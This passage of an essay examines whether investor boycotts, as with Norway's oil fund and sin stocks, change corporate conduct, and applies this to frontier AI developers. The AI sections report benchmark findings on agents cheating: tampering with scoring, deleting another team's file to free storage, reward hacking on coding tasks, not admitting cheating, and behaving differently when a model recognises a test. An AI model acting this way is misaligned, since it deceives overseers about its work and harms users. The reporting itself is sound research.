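According to Urgewald, the insurers AXA and Generali copied Norway's 30 percent threshold and added a limit of 20 million tons of coal a year. Norway followed in September 2019 with absolute limits of 20 million tonnes for miners and 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity for power producers. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's fund, first applied these limits in 2020, according to its *Exclusion and observation of coal companies*. It excluded Glencore, Anglo American, RWE, Sasol and AGL Energy, and put BHP, Enel, Uniper and Vistra under observation.

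An absolute limit stops a company from hiding a large coal business inside a larger group, but the company can still get under the limit by selling mines. A company that digs 25 million tonnes a year can sell a mine that produces 5 million and pass. A company with a 30-million-tonne business could split it into two halves that both pass. Neither response reduces the amount of coal burned.

### Grading the developers

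AI has no measure as simple as tonnes of coal. The best-known scale for whole companies is the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to review nine developers on 37 indicators. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each reviewer graded the domains against absolute standards and decided how to weigh the evidence. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and averaged the reviewers' results.

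| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | July score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

A fund that required at least a B- would exclude all nine companies. With a minimum of C+, it could own only Anthropic, and with a minimum of C, it could also own OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A fund that excluded only companies with failing grades could own six of the nine.

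Five of the eight developers graded in both editions moved between December and July, but none crossed the C line. The imagined fund would therefore have treated xAI no differently after it dropped from fourth place to seventh, or Meta after it climbed from sixth to fourth. A cut-off at D would have captured more of these changes, because Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all fell below it.

A C starts at 2.0, and Google DeepMind passes by only 0.01. If one of the seven reviewers had marked it one step lower in every domain, its average would have fallen by about 0.04 and it would have failed. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. A fund would find it hard to defend moving billions of dollars over such small differences, so it could reasonably wait for two failing grades in a row before selling. A developer that improved would then want to know whether readmission also took two editions.

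An investor concerned mainly about losing control of AI might prefer the grade for existential safety. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI already had some of the worst possible grades on this measure in December. In July, six of the nine developers got an F, and none scored above a D+. A threshold of C would therefore exclude every developer, most of them by a wide margin, and would work much like a blanket ban until a developer came close to meeting it.

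The fund could replace the threshold with a sliding scale, owning more of a developer as its score rose. xAI and Google DeepMind would then each gain something from every tenth of a point, but the gain would be small. If the $900 million from the earlier example were the reward for rising from 0 to 4, each tenth of a point would be worth about $22 million. A developer would have to raise its score by 2.8 points to justify a $625 million testing program. A fund could also reward improvement, as the UK label does. Of the eight developers with two grades, only Meta would have qualified in July, with a grade well below Anthropic's.

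A developer that wants a better score will look for the easiest points. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, the most in any domain, but reviewers are free to choose the weights, so that domain may not count the most. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can raise its score with "relatively modest effort". It advises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, which would take a competent team a few months at most. It advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, which would reduce their control over every major release.

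If both kinds of change earn points, a company just below the threshold will probably publish the document, even though the institute complains that existing frameworks sometimes lack numerical limits, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second when it assessed the risk management of 12 companies in 2025, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking reflects only one panel's judgment, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking matches how the companies' models behave.

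### Testing the models instead

Tests of models depend less on what companies write about themselves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

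Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent.

The table shows how four developers would fare under different rules. For the cheating tests, it judges each developer by its best model.

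| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index grade of C+ or better | passes | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Index grade of C or better | passes | passes | passes | excluded |
| Cheats in under 1% of runs | excluded | passes | excluded | excluded |
| Cheats in under 5% of runs | passes | passes | excluded | excluded |
| Cheats in under 10% of runs | passes | passes | passes | excluded |

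The strictest index rule leaves only Anthropic, while the strictest cheating rule leaves only OpenAI. Neither result is wrong, because the index covers a company's governance and plans as well as its products, while the benchmark covers one kind of misbehavior. Other benchmarks in the tracker rank developers differently again. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A fund that chose its benchmark after seeing the results could exclude almost any developer it wanted to.

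The results are also quite uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate is 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be above or below a 5 percent limit.

Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, saw an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at one early set of programming tasks. Better models may explain part of the gap between that figure and Anthropic's 4.1 percent, but a 5 percent limit is meaningful only if the test is specified.

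Developers seem able to change how often their models cheat on tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in AISI's cybersecurity tests. The rate showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI infers that a company's training methods have a large influence. This makes cheating a more sensible target for a threshold than something the developer cannot control. But AISI treats its rates as lower bounds, because its monitoring system may miss some cases, and the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

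### Best model, worst model or policies

The table judges each developer by its best model, so Google passes a 10 percent limit because of Gemini 4 Neon, even though it also developed the worst model in the test. Judging by the worst model would exclude Google at 10 percent, and Anthropic too, because the older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs. A developer could respond by repairing or retiring its worst model, which would benefit its users. It could also try to keep models that cheat often away from the testers. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models but has cheating results for only 20, so a rule about the worst *tested* model would cover only some of the models on sale.

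An average of the models' cheating rates, weighted by use, would reflect the harm more closely. Suppose a developer's flagship handles a fifth of its traffic and cheats in 4 percent of tasks, while a cheap model handles the rest and cheats in 40 percent. The developer would score 4 percent under the best-model rule, but its customers would encounter cheating in almost 33 percent of tasks.

Even that average ignores scale, as Norway's original coal rule did. A developer whose models cheat in 1 percent of a billion tasks causes 10 million incidents, twice as many as one whose models cheat in half of 10 million tasks. A cap on total incidents would account for scale, but it would tend to exclude the most popular developer even if that developer was careful. It would also require reliable figures for how many tasks each model handles.

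Gaming is a problem for all these rules. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and it says it pays for its public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to developers, a conflict of interest it tries to manage with a written policy. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the automated judge found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this influence a real choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed as a result. If investors tie money to a test score, developers will have one more reason not to train this behavior away.

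When a developer responds to a failed test, it may fix the underlying problem or only the behavior that was tested. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release with some of the protective filters switched off. An early variant rarely refused requests related to evading biological screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on that task. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI evidently could make the change quickly, but a perfect score on a task the developer already knows about is weaker evidence of a broader fix than the same score on a new task.

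Policies can cover things that tests of released models cannot, such as how a developer handles unreleased models and who has the authority to stop a launch. But developers can easily rewrite their policies, as some did when they weakened their pledges to pause. A fund could instead require a recurring action, such as giving outside testers access before every major release and letting them publish what they find. Investors could check this for each model, and a developer could not satisfy it by tuning a model for one benchmark.

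Giving testers access would not guarantee good results, so the fund might also require the results to stay within a limit, using questions the developer has not seen. Each added condition makes the threshold harder to pass without real reform, but it also makes reform more burdensome. If that burden outweighs the benefit of having the fund back as an investor, the developer will do without the fund.

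## Share prices: what happened to shunned companies

If refusals make capital more expensive for a company, its share price should fall. The company in the earlier example earns $8 a year per share. If a boycott cuts its share price from $100 to $80, existing owners lose a fifth of their shares' value, and anyone who buys afterwards earns 10 percent a year instead of 8. Researchers use event studies to look for the price drop and long-run comparisons to look for the higher yearly return.

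### How researchers look for an effect

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would normally have had. Researchers estimate the normal return from the preceding months. A share that usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market should lose 1.5 percent on a day when the market loses 1 percent. If it loses 2 percent on the day a large fund announces a boycott, the abnormal return is −0.5 percent.

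One such result means little, because shares often move by a percent or two for reasons unrelated to the announcement. Averaging over many announcements removes much of this noise, but small effects require large samples. The half a basis point in the earlier AI illustration would lower a share price by about 0.06 percent. If abnormal returns typically vary by 2 percent a day, a study would need more than 4,000 separate announcements to distinguish that effect from zero.

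An event study also misses any fall before the announcement, and investors may have known about a campaign for months. When a price does fall, it may be because investors now expect lost customers or new laws, rather than because too few people are willing to buy the shares.

A long-run comparison takes the average return on shunned companies over many years and subtracts the return on similar companies that nobody shuns. A higher return on the shunned companies may mean that buyers demanded more for owning what others refuse, in which case the companies' capital costs more. It may also compensate shareholders for a risk that the researchers did not measure, such as lawsuits. Or it may be luck. If people keep smoking more than investors expected, tobacco shareholders do well even though the companies' cost of capital never changed.

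The same boycott can also appear to have lowered returns or raised them, depending on which years a study covers. In the example above, a study that includes the fall to $80 finds very poor returns, while one that starts a year later finds very high ones.

### The boycott of South Africa

Campaigners against apartheid pressed investors to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and pressed the companies to leave. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, call this the most important boycott by lawmakers and shareholders up to that time. They found that announcements of political pressure, shareholder pressure and company withdrawals had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's financial markets.

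The study's explanation is that the companies did very little business in South Africa. A company that gets 1 percent of its value from a country loses at most 1 percent by leaving, and less if it can sell the operations for a fair price. With so little to lose, a company might leave under even weak pressure, and its share price would hardly move whether it left or stayed. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the boycott cost companies much money, but it does not show that the boycott failed to change what they did.

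Teoh and colleagues also found weak evidence that institutions increased their shareholdings when companies withdrew. One would expect this if some investors were keeping a promise to return.

An oil company could leave South Africa and keep operating elsewhere, but a frontier AI developer would give up most of its business if it stopped training frontier models. Accepting outside testing would be more like leaving South Africa, since it costs a small fraction of the developer's value.

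### Tobacco, alcohol and gambling

Investors have long shunned "sin stocks", the shares of companies that sell alcohol, tobacco or gambling. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that pension plans and similar institutions, which have to worry about public disapproval, held less of these stocks than mutual funds and hedge funds did. The companies also had fewer analysts covering them and higher expected returns than comparable companies.

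The estimate of the gap comes from an earlier version of the paper. According to NYU Stern's *New Study Finds That Investors Gain 2.5% a Year*, between 1926 and 2006 the sin stocks earned 2.5 percent a year more, after adjusting for risk, than shares in comparable companies that sold soft drinks, food and entertainment. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap measured over eighty years, so this is some of the best evidence that shunning can raise the cost of capital.

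But refusal probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At 2.5 percentage points, it is more than 500 times the 0.44 basis points that Berk and van Binsbergen calculated for modern socially responsible funds. If sin stocks made up 2 percent of the market and had a correlation of 0.8 with other shares, as in the earlier example of a small target, investors with about 98 percent of all wealth would have to refuse them to produce a gap that large. Either the formula leaves out something important or much of the gap has another cause.

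Lawsuits are an obvious possible explanation, especially for tobacco, and Hong and Kacperczyk think litigation risk contributes. They add that social disapproval makes such lawsuits more likely, so the two explanations overlap.

Luo and Balvers (2017), in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, offer an explanation that gives refusal a larger role. Someone who buys a shunned share takes the risk that more investors will join the boycott later and push the price down. That risk affects many companies at once, including some that nobody has targeted, so buyers cannot easily avoid it by holding many different shares. Luo and Balvers found that investors earned an extra return for bearing this risk, even after accounting for litigation, neglect by investors and how hard the shares were to trade. The extra return also varied with the relative wealth of socially responsible investors,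 as one would expect if their refusals cause it.

Even if refusal accounts for the entire gap, these studies measure only returns, not whether tobacco companies sold fewer cigarettes. A company that pays for its factories out of profits can keep operating for a very long time despite a low share price.

### Companies that enter and leave a responsible index

Tobacco companies differ from soft drink companies in many ways besides their reputation. One way to avoid this problem is to follow the same company as investors' view of it changes. Berk and van Binsbergen did this using the membership of the FTSE4Good US index from 2002 to 2021. For each quarter, they compared companies' returns with whether each company was in the index, joined it or left it. They accounted separately for moves in and out of the ordinary US index, because those moves can also affect prices.

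Share prices rose by 24 basis points, or about a quarter of a percent, when companies joined the responsible index, but this increase was too small to distinguish from zero. For a company with steady earnings and an 8 percent cost of capital, an increase of that size would lower the cost of capital by about 2 basis points. The average difference in returns between members and other companies was also close to zero, positive in some versions of the calculation and negative in others.

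This is decent evidence that dropping out of such an index costs a company very little. But very little money followed the index. By Berk and van Binsbergen's figures, the largest social index fund held $12 billion in 2021, about 0.02 percent of a US stock market worth about $50 trillion, and all such funds together held just over $200 billion. A fund that small can sell a company's shares without noticeably affecting their price, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a third of investors refused to hold them.

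Like an event study, the test also misses any price change that came before the quarter in which a company joined or left.

### Larger gaps in expected returns

Studies disagree about whether green or polluting companies have earned more. Eskildsen, Ibert and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of the True Greenium*, repeated this work with 19 measures of how green a company is. Some results were significant individually, but none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A researcher who tries a hundred combinations of measures and methods should expect about five to look significant by chance.

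They therefore switched from past returns to expected returns, which they calculated from share prices and forecasts of companies' profits. This measure, called the implied cost of capital, varies much less than past returns, and a fall in price during the study does not distort it in the way it distorts past returns.

Eskildsen and colleagues measured each company's greenness by the share of it that sustainable funds owned. They found that the greenest third of companies had an expected return 82 basis points lower than the least green third. The gap was wider in greener countries, and it grew between 2009 and 2022 as sustainable investing became more common. Both patterns are consistent with investors' preferences causing the gap, although fear of climate regulation probably grew over the same years.

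The gap is nearly 190 times what Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives. Eskildsen and colleagues attribute the formula's low figure to its inputs, which assume few sustainable investors and a high correlation between green and polluting shares. Their own method relies on analysts' forecasts, so if analysts are too optimistic about oil companies' profits, it will overstate those companies' cost of capital.

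A gap of this size would still provide only a modest incentive. Eskildsen and colleagues estimate that sustainable investing has about the same effect as a carbon tax of $4.20 per ton of carbon dioxide, while the economist William Nordhaus recommends a tax of at least $43.

### The cost of capital that managers use

Companies fund most of their investments with retained profits. No outside investor quotes a price for this money, so managers estimate the return their shareholders would want on it. Suppose a company can build a plant that would return 8.5 percent a year. Its managers will build the plant if they estimate their cost of capital at 8 percent, but not if they estimate it at 9 percent. If they choose 9 percent because they think investors dislike the industry, they will not build the plant even if the true figure is 8.004 percent.

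Oh and colleagues, who found the 1-point gap between green and polluting companies, collected the cost-of-capital figures that managers gave on conference calls with investors. In 2017, for example, Air Canada gave a figure of 7.6 percent. The researchers searched calls from 2002 to 2022, read about 110,000 paragraphs containing relevant keywords, and found 3,200 figures from 1,200 companies in 20 countries. Companies that reported a higher cost of capital went on to invest less, which suggests that managers use these figures.

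Until 2016 green and polluting companies gave similar figures, but by 2023 the gap had reached 2 percentage points. Oh and colleagues also found a similar difference within companies. At 53 large energy and utility companies, including Shell and BP, the figure was about 1 percentage point lower for renewable energy divisions than for fossil fuel divisions. This makes it less likely that the gap comes from an unrelated difference between the companies.

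It is much less clear that divestment caused the gap. The gap widened as the money in sustainable funds grew, with a correlation of 0.95, but any two things that rise steadily over the same few years will be highly correlated. Oh and colleagues leave open whether the cause was investors' tastes, differences in risk or managers' own views. The gap opened mainly because green companies' figures fell sharply, which looks more like a reward for companies that investors favored than a penalty for those they refused.

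The evidence on conduct is weaker still. In sectors where the gap was 1 point larger, companies pledged to cut their emissions by about 10 percent more, but they may not keep those pledges.

When the market barely reacts, a refusal can still matter by changing what managers believe. A developer's executives might see a famous fund sell its shares, conclude that investors now care about safety, and approve a testing program they would otherwise have rejected. The effect would last only as long as that belief, which the executives would probably revise if their next share sale attracted far more buyers than it needed.

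### What share prices can show about AI developers

By December 2026, most of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* were publicly traded or part of a publicly traded company, but few had shares whose price mainly reflected frontier AI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and Alibaba Cloud to Alibaba, and Meta earns its money from advertising. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January, and Anthropic began trading on November 19 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). OpenAI was still private, and DeepSeek and Mistral appear to have been private too.

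The effect of a refusal on share prices would be hard to detect in an event study when the AI developer is part of a large company. If an AI division makes up a tenth of its parent's value and a refusal cuts the division's value by 5 percent, the parent's shares fall by 0.5 percent, which is an ordinary daily movement. An investor who sells Alphabet shares over safety at Google DeepMind also gives up a stake in Google Search and YouTube.

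Anthropic's shares are a better test, but by December 4 they had traded for only 11 days, which is too short to establish how they normally move with the market. On the first day, they closed 17 percent above the offer price while US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The table shows how far the share price of a $1.5 trillion company with steady earnings would fall if its cost of capital rose from 8 percent by each of the gaps above. A fast-growing company's shares would fall further, because more of their value depends on profits in the distant future.

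| Source of the estimate | Rise in cost of capital | Fall in share price | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, formula | 0.44 basis points | 0.055% | $0.8 billion |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, index test | about 2 basis points | 0.24% | $3.6 billion |
| Eskildsen and colleagues, greenest and least green thirds | 82 basis points | 9% | $140 billion |
| Hong and Kacperczyk, sin stocks | 250 basis points | 24% | $360 billion |

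The top two effects are too small to detect in a single company's share price. The bottom two would be visible if they happened all at once, but they built up over years or decades of broad disapproval of whole industries. A fund dropping one developer for a poor safety grade is much closer to the index test.

The valuations of private companies are just as hard to interpret. In September OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing as its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned about safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). In September the company had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but by December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes'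 *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) attributes the change to weaker investor interest than the company expected.

That is a drop of at least 11 percent, about what a 1-percentage-point rise in the cost of capital would produce. Some investors may have declined because of safety concerns, but others may have feared an AI bubble or preferred Anthropic. The valuation would be the same in each case, so the only way to learn their reasons is to ask the investors who declined.

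## Excluded companies: what they changed

Norway's oil fund named the companies it refused to invest in and gave its reasons, so researchers can check whether those companies later changed what the fund objected to. About one in seven changed enough for the fund to lift the exclusion. A separate study finds that excluded companies cut their emissions. It is much harder to show that the fund caused either change.

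### How the fund excluded companies

The news site Trellis put the fund's value at $2.1 trillion at the end of 2025 and its average stake in a company at 1.5 percent. Until Norway suspended new exclusions that November, an independent Council on Ethics looked for companies in the portfolio that broke the fund's guidelines. It searched news reports and databases, took tips from campaign groups, and sometimes hired consultants to investigate factories and plantations. It then wrote to the company with questions. If the council objected to the company's conduct rather than its products, the company could also comment on a draft of the recommendation. The council had 363 companies under assessment in 2025 and made 17 recommendations to exclude, according to the *Introduction* to its 2025 report.

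Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, took over the final decision on exclusions from the Ministry of Finance in 2015. It could exclude coal companies without the council's advice. The bank usually sold its shares before announcing an exclusion so that the news would not lower the sale price. The council published its reasons and reviewed the excluded companies every year, and it recommended readmission if the grounds for exclusion no longer applied.

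Many investors keep their exclusions private, but Norway's list includes a name, a date and a stated reason for each exclusion over two decades. Researchers can also study the weeks when the fund was selling separately from the day the public found out. The exclusions are not a clean natural experiment, because the council deliberately picked the worst offenders.

### Returns and share prices

*The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) studied 189 companies that the fund excluded between 2005 and 2021. The fund excluded 122 of them for their products (75 for coal, 26 for weapons and 21 for tobacco) and 67 for conduct such as pollution or human rights abuses. A portfolio that held each company from the month after its exclusion until its readmission earned about 5 percent a year more than expected for its risk. Companies that the fund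 later readmitted had earned an excess return of 5.6 percent a year while excluded, but no significant excess return after readmission.

If exclusion caused that gap, it would lower the share price of the company in the earlier example from $100, at an 8 percent cost of equity, to about $62, at 13 percent. Readmission would then raise the price by more than 60 percent, so the company's managers would have a strong reason to seek it.

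However, Berle and colleagues found no evidence that the fund caused the gap. Share prices dipped when it announced an exclusion, but the effect was no longer significant a week later. Prices also did not fall in the two months before the announcement, when the fund was usually selling. The companies seem to have earned similar excess returns in the two years before exclusion, although that estimate is not statistically significant. Berle and colleagues suggest that investors learned little from the exclusions because they already knew, for example, which companies produced coal. They treat the 5 percent as a possible upper bound on the effect of many investors avoiding the same companies.

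The fall in returns after readmission is also less certain than it sounds, because so few companies were readmitted. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points a month, so readmitted companies could still have earned an extra 5 percent a year without the study detecting it.

An earlier study of 116 exclusions, Atta-Darkua's *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (2017), found the same short-lived dip. The average company lost $65 million, or 1.1 percent of its value, around the day of the announcement. The loss reached 1.75 percent five days afterwards but reversed within two working weeks.

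Share prices fell by similar amounts when the fund had owned no shares in the company, and when the council published a recommendation to exclude the company but the authorities rejected it. This suggests that investors were reacting to bad publicity, not to the loss of a shareholder. If so, a small fund with a good reputation for research might cause almost as large a dip as a big one, but there is little reason to expect its dip to last longer.

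The dip probably ended because other investors did not share the objection. Over the following year, pension funds and endowments reduced their ownership of excluded companies by about 21 percent, but total institutional ownership fell by only about 1 percent. Index funds and high-dividend funds increased their holdings by more than mutual funds overall. The dip lasted longer for North American companies, perhaps because more investors there cared about the council's findings.

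Atta-Darkua found no clear rise in share price when the fund readmitted a company. The sample had only nine readmissions, and investors might have expected some of them, but a sudden 60 percent jump would have been hard to miss. Managers who watched the share price would have seen little reward for getting off the list.

### How companies got off the list

According to Berle and colleagues, the fund had readmitted 26 of the 189 companies, or 14 percent. Its stated reasons differ greatly in what they show about the companies' conduct.

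Walmart is the best-known case. The fund excluded it in 2006 over child labor at its suppliers, discrimination against women, dangerous working conditions and efforts to keep out unions. The council had written that it saw no sign Walmart planned to change. By the time the fund readmitted Walmart in 2019, the company had settled the outstanding employee lawsuits and set up a system to certify and audit its suppliers. These changes were real, but they took 13 years, and many others were also pressing for them. Walmart had bought full-page newspaper ads to answer its critics more than a year before the exclusion. Berle and colleagues note that it may have started the audits because consumers were threatening a boycott.

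Norway's government pension fund excluded the mining company Rio Tinto in 2008 because of severe environmental damage from the Grasberg mine in Indonesia. The fund readmitted Rio Tinto in 2019 because the company had sold its interest in the mine the year before. The sale let the fund invest in Rio Tinto without being complicit in the damage, but the mine kept operating under other owners and became no cleaner as a result of the sale.

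Two Thai shipping companies, Precious Shipping and Thoresen Thai Agencies, seem more likely to have responded to the objection itself. The fund excluded them for sending old ships to be broken up on beaches in Bangladesh. Both stopped, and the fund readmitted them. They could end this practice without leaving the shipping business, so even modest pressure might have been enough. But they might have stopped anyway.

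The fund can also readmit a company that has not changed its behavior. It excluded the Chinese vehicle maker Dongfeng for supplying military equipment to Myanmar, and readmitted it in 2014 after international sanctions on the country ended. The review committee's 2026 proposals would similarly readmit several companies from allied countries that make nuclear weapons, according to NHH.

Berle and colleagues found that companies excluded for their conduct left the list at more than twice the rate of those excluded for their products, after accounting for general ethical ratings. The fund had excluded 75 coal companies, but the study lists only three that got back in. This is what one would expect if companies are more likely to reform when they have less to change, since a shipping company can dispose of its old ships differently but a coal miner has to become a different kind of business.

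Theory also predicts that companies that need new money will try harder to be readmitted. Among companies that the fund readmitted and that stayed on the stock market, 58 percent later sold new shares. Only 37 percent of the companies still on the list had sold new shares while excluded. The difference fits the theory, but the researchers call this evidence suggestive because so few companies returned. The same figures also show that 56 companies raised money from shareholders while the world's largest sovereign wealth fund refused to own them.

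### Lower emissions after exclusion

*Are exclusions by large public investors effective*, by Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin, reaches a much more favorable conclusion, that exclusion compelled companies to behave more responsibly. The study examined 156 companies that the fund excluded up to 2019. It found that their greenhouse gas emissions fell relative to their assets, that they spent more on equipment and research, and that their ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance practices, rose by about 13 points out of 100.

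The table compares the excluded companies with others of similar size, debt and growth. It gives each group's average emissions relative to assets, before and after exclusion.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded companies | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| Comparison companies still in the fund | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Comparison companies outside the fund | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The excluded companies' average emissions fell by 39 percent, while the averages for both comparison groups rose slightly. But the excluded companies started with more than three times the emissions of the others, because the researchers did not match companies on emissions. A coal-fired power company and a hotel chain can have the same size, debt and growth. If coal power declines for any reason, only the power company's emissions will fall, even if no investor has excluded it. A better comparison would be with coal companies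 just under the fund's 30 percent limit, which faced the same fuel prices and climate policies.

Chowdhury and colleagues checked whether the companies were already improving by pretending that each exclusion had happened five years earlier and comparing the three years before that date with the three years after. They found no significant change, so a steady decline that began long before exclusion does not explain the result. However, the test cannot rule out a decline that began at about the same time as exclusion. The fund excluded dozens of coal companies in April 2016, four months after governments adopted the Paris climate agreement. For those companies, the test covers the years around 2011, before the agreement could have affected them.

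Emissions fell more for companies excluded after 2015. They also fell more in countries where people worried more about climate change. An excluded company may well care more about its reputation where the public shares the fund's concerns. But such countries are also likely to have stricter climate laws, which would reduce emissions even without the exclusions.

The finding on investment is harder to rely on, because the study is an unfinished draft and its figures for capital spending conflict. One table gives an overall average of 0.07 for excluded companies, while another gives 0.46 before exclusion and 0.77 after it. An overall average cannot be lower than both of its parts, so either one table is wrong or they measure different things. If investment did rise, the companies cannot have been very short of money, but they might have been spending on either cleaner equipment or expansion.

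Even if the emissions estimate is accurate, it does not contradict the low rate of readmission, because the studies measure different outcomes. Suppose a power company gets 80 percent of its income from coal and cuts that share to 40 percent. Its emissions may fall by almost half, but its coal share is still above the 30 percent limit, so it stays on the exclusion list. Chowdhury and colleagues would record a large improvement that would not appear in Berle and colleagues' readmission rate.

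A company can also reduce its emissions without addressing the reason for its exclusion. Of the 189 exclusions that Berle and colleagues studied, 110 had nothing to do with coal or greenhouse gases. Walmart, for example, could have halved its emissions without settling any labor disputes. Readmission is the stricter measure because it requires that the original objection no longer apply, but Rio Tinto's case shows that readmission does not guarantee less harm.

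Sales of mines and power plants also affect the emissions study, because they lower the seller's emissions but not the total. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) found that American companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to companies that faced less of it, often ones they already did business with. The plants polluted as much as before, but the sellers got better ESG ratings. An AI developer could similarly improve its grade by moving a risky project to an ungraded partner.

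To find out whether exclusion reduces pollution, researchers would therefore have to follow the plants as well as the companies. If excluded owners closed or cleaned up their plants more often than similar owners that weren't excluded, that would be much better evidence than a fall in the excluded companies' total pollution.

### Companies that reform before exclusion

Both studies of Norway's list begin with companies that the fund excluded, so they miss any that reformed in time to avoid exclusion. This could make the policy look weaker than it is. Nobody knows how many companies the threat of exclusion persuaded to reform, but if there were another 50, then 76 of 239 companies would have responded, or 32 percent instead of 14.

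Between 2015 and 2025, the council was in contact with about 60 companies a year and met about 125 in total, usually at the company's request, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. This suggests that managers thought the decision was worth some of their time, though they may have hoped to change the council's mind rather than their own conduct. The council also found that companies did not always put their policies into practice, so it asked for evidence such as action plans and reports from whistleblowers.

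Some companies spent time under observation, normally four years, knowing that exclusion might follow. The bank ended 12 of these observations between 2015 and 2025. It excluded two of the companies and released the other ten because the risk of serious violations was no longer unacceptable. Ten out of 12 is a far better record than 14 percent, and it is consistent with Danthine and Hugard's view that a threat works better than a sale. But the ten cases do not show how many companies would have improved without the threat, because the bank may have chosen observation for companies it already expected to improve, and some risks may have faded for other reasons.

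Gantchev, Giannetti and Li looked for the effect of such threats more broadly in *Does Money Talk?* (2022), which studied companies after news reports of environmental or social incidents, such as pollution or the mistreatment of workers. The companies tended to improve their policies afterwards, which the researchers attribute partly to managers' fear that shareholders would sell and push down the share price. If this is right, the threat of selling can change companies' conduct even when few investors sell. But such news also alarms customers, employees and regulators, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to shareholders.

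The evidence on funds that market themselves as socially responsible is less encouraging. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues studied American mutual funds of this kind from 2010 to 2019. The funds did choose better companies. Companies with much more of their stock in such funds emitted about half as much pollution per dollar of sales, and their employees had fewer injuries and were more satisfied.

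To see whether the funds also improved the companies, the researchers used the star ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to mutual funds. A fund that barely earns an extra star is nearly identical to one that barely misses it, but investors put more money into the fund with the extra star, which then buys more shares in the companies it selects. The resulting differences in ownership are unrelated to how the companies were going to behave, so the ratings provide a much better natural experiment than Norway's list.

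Heath and colleagues used 18 measures of company conduct, including emissions, injuries, employee satisfaction and board diversity. Extra money from responsible funds led to no significant improvement in pollution, employee well-being or board diversity, even two or three years later. Funds that promised to press companies for change were no more effective at improving conduct than funds that made no such promise. The researchers also checked that their tests could have detected a meaningful change.

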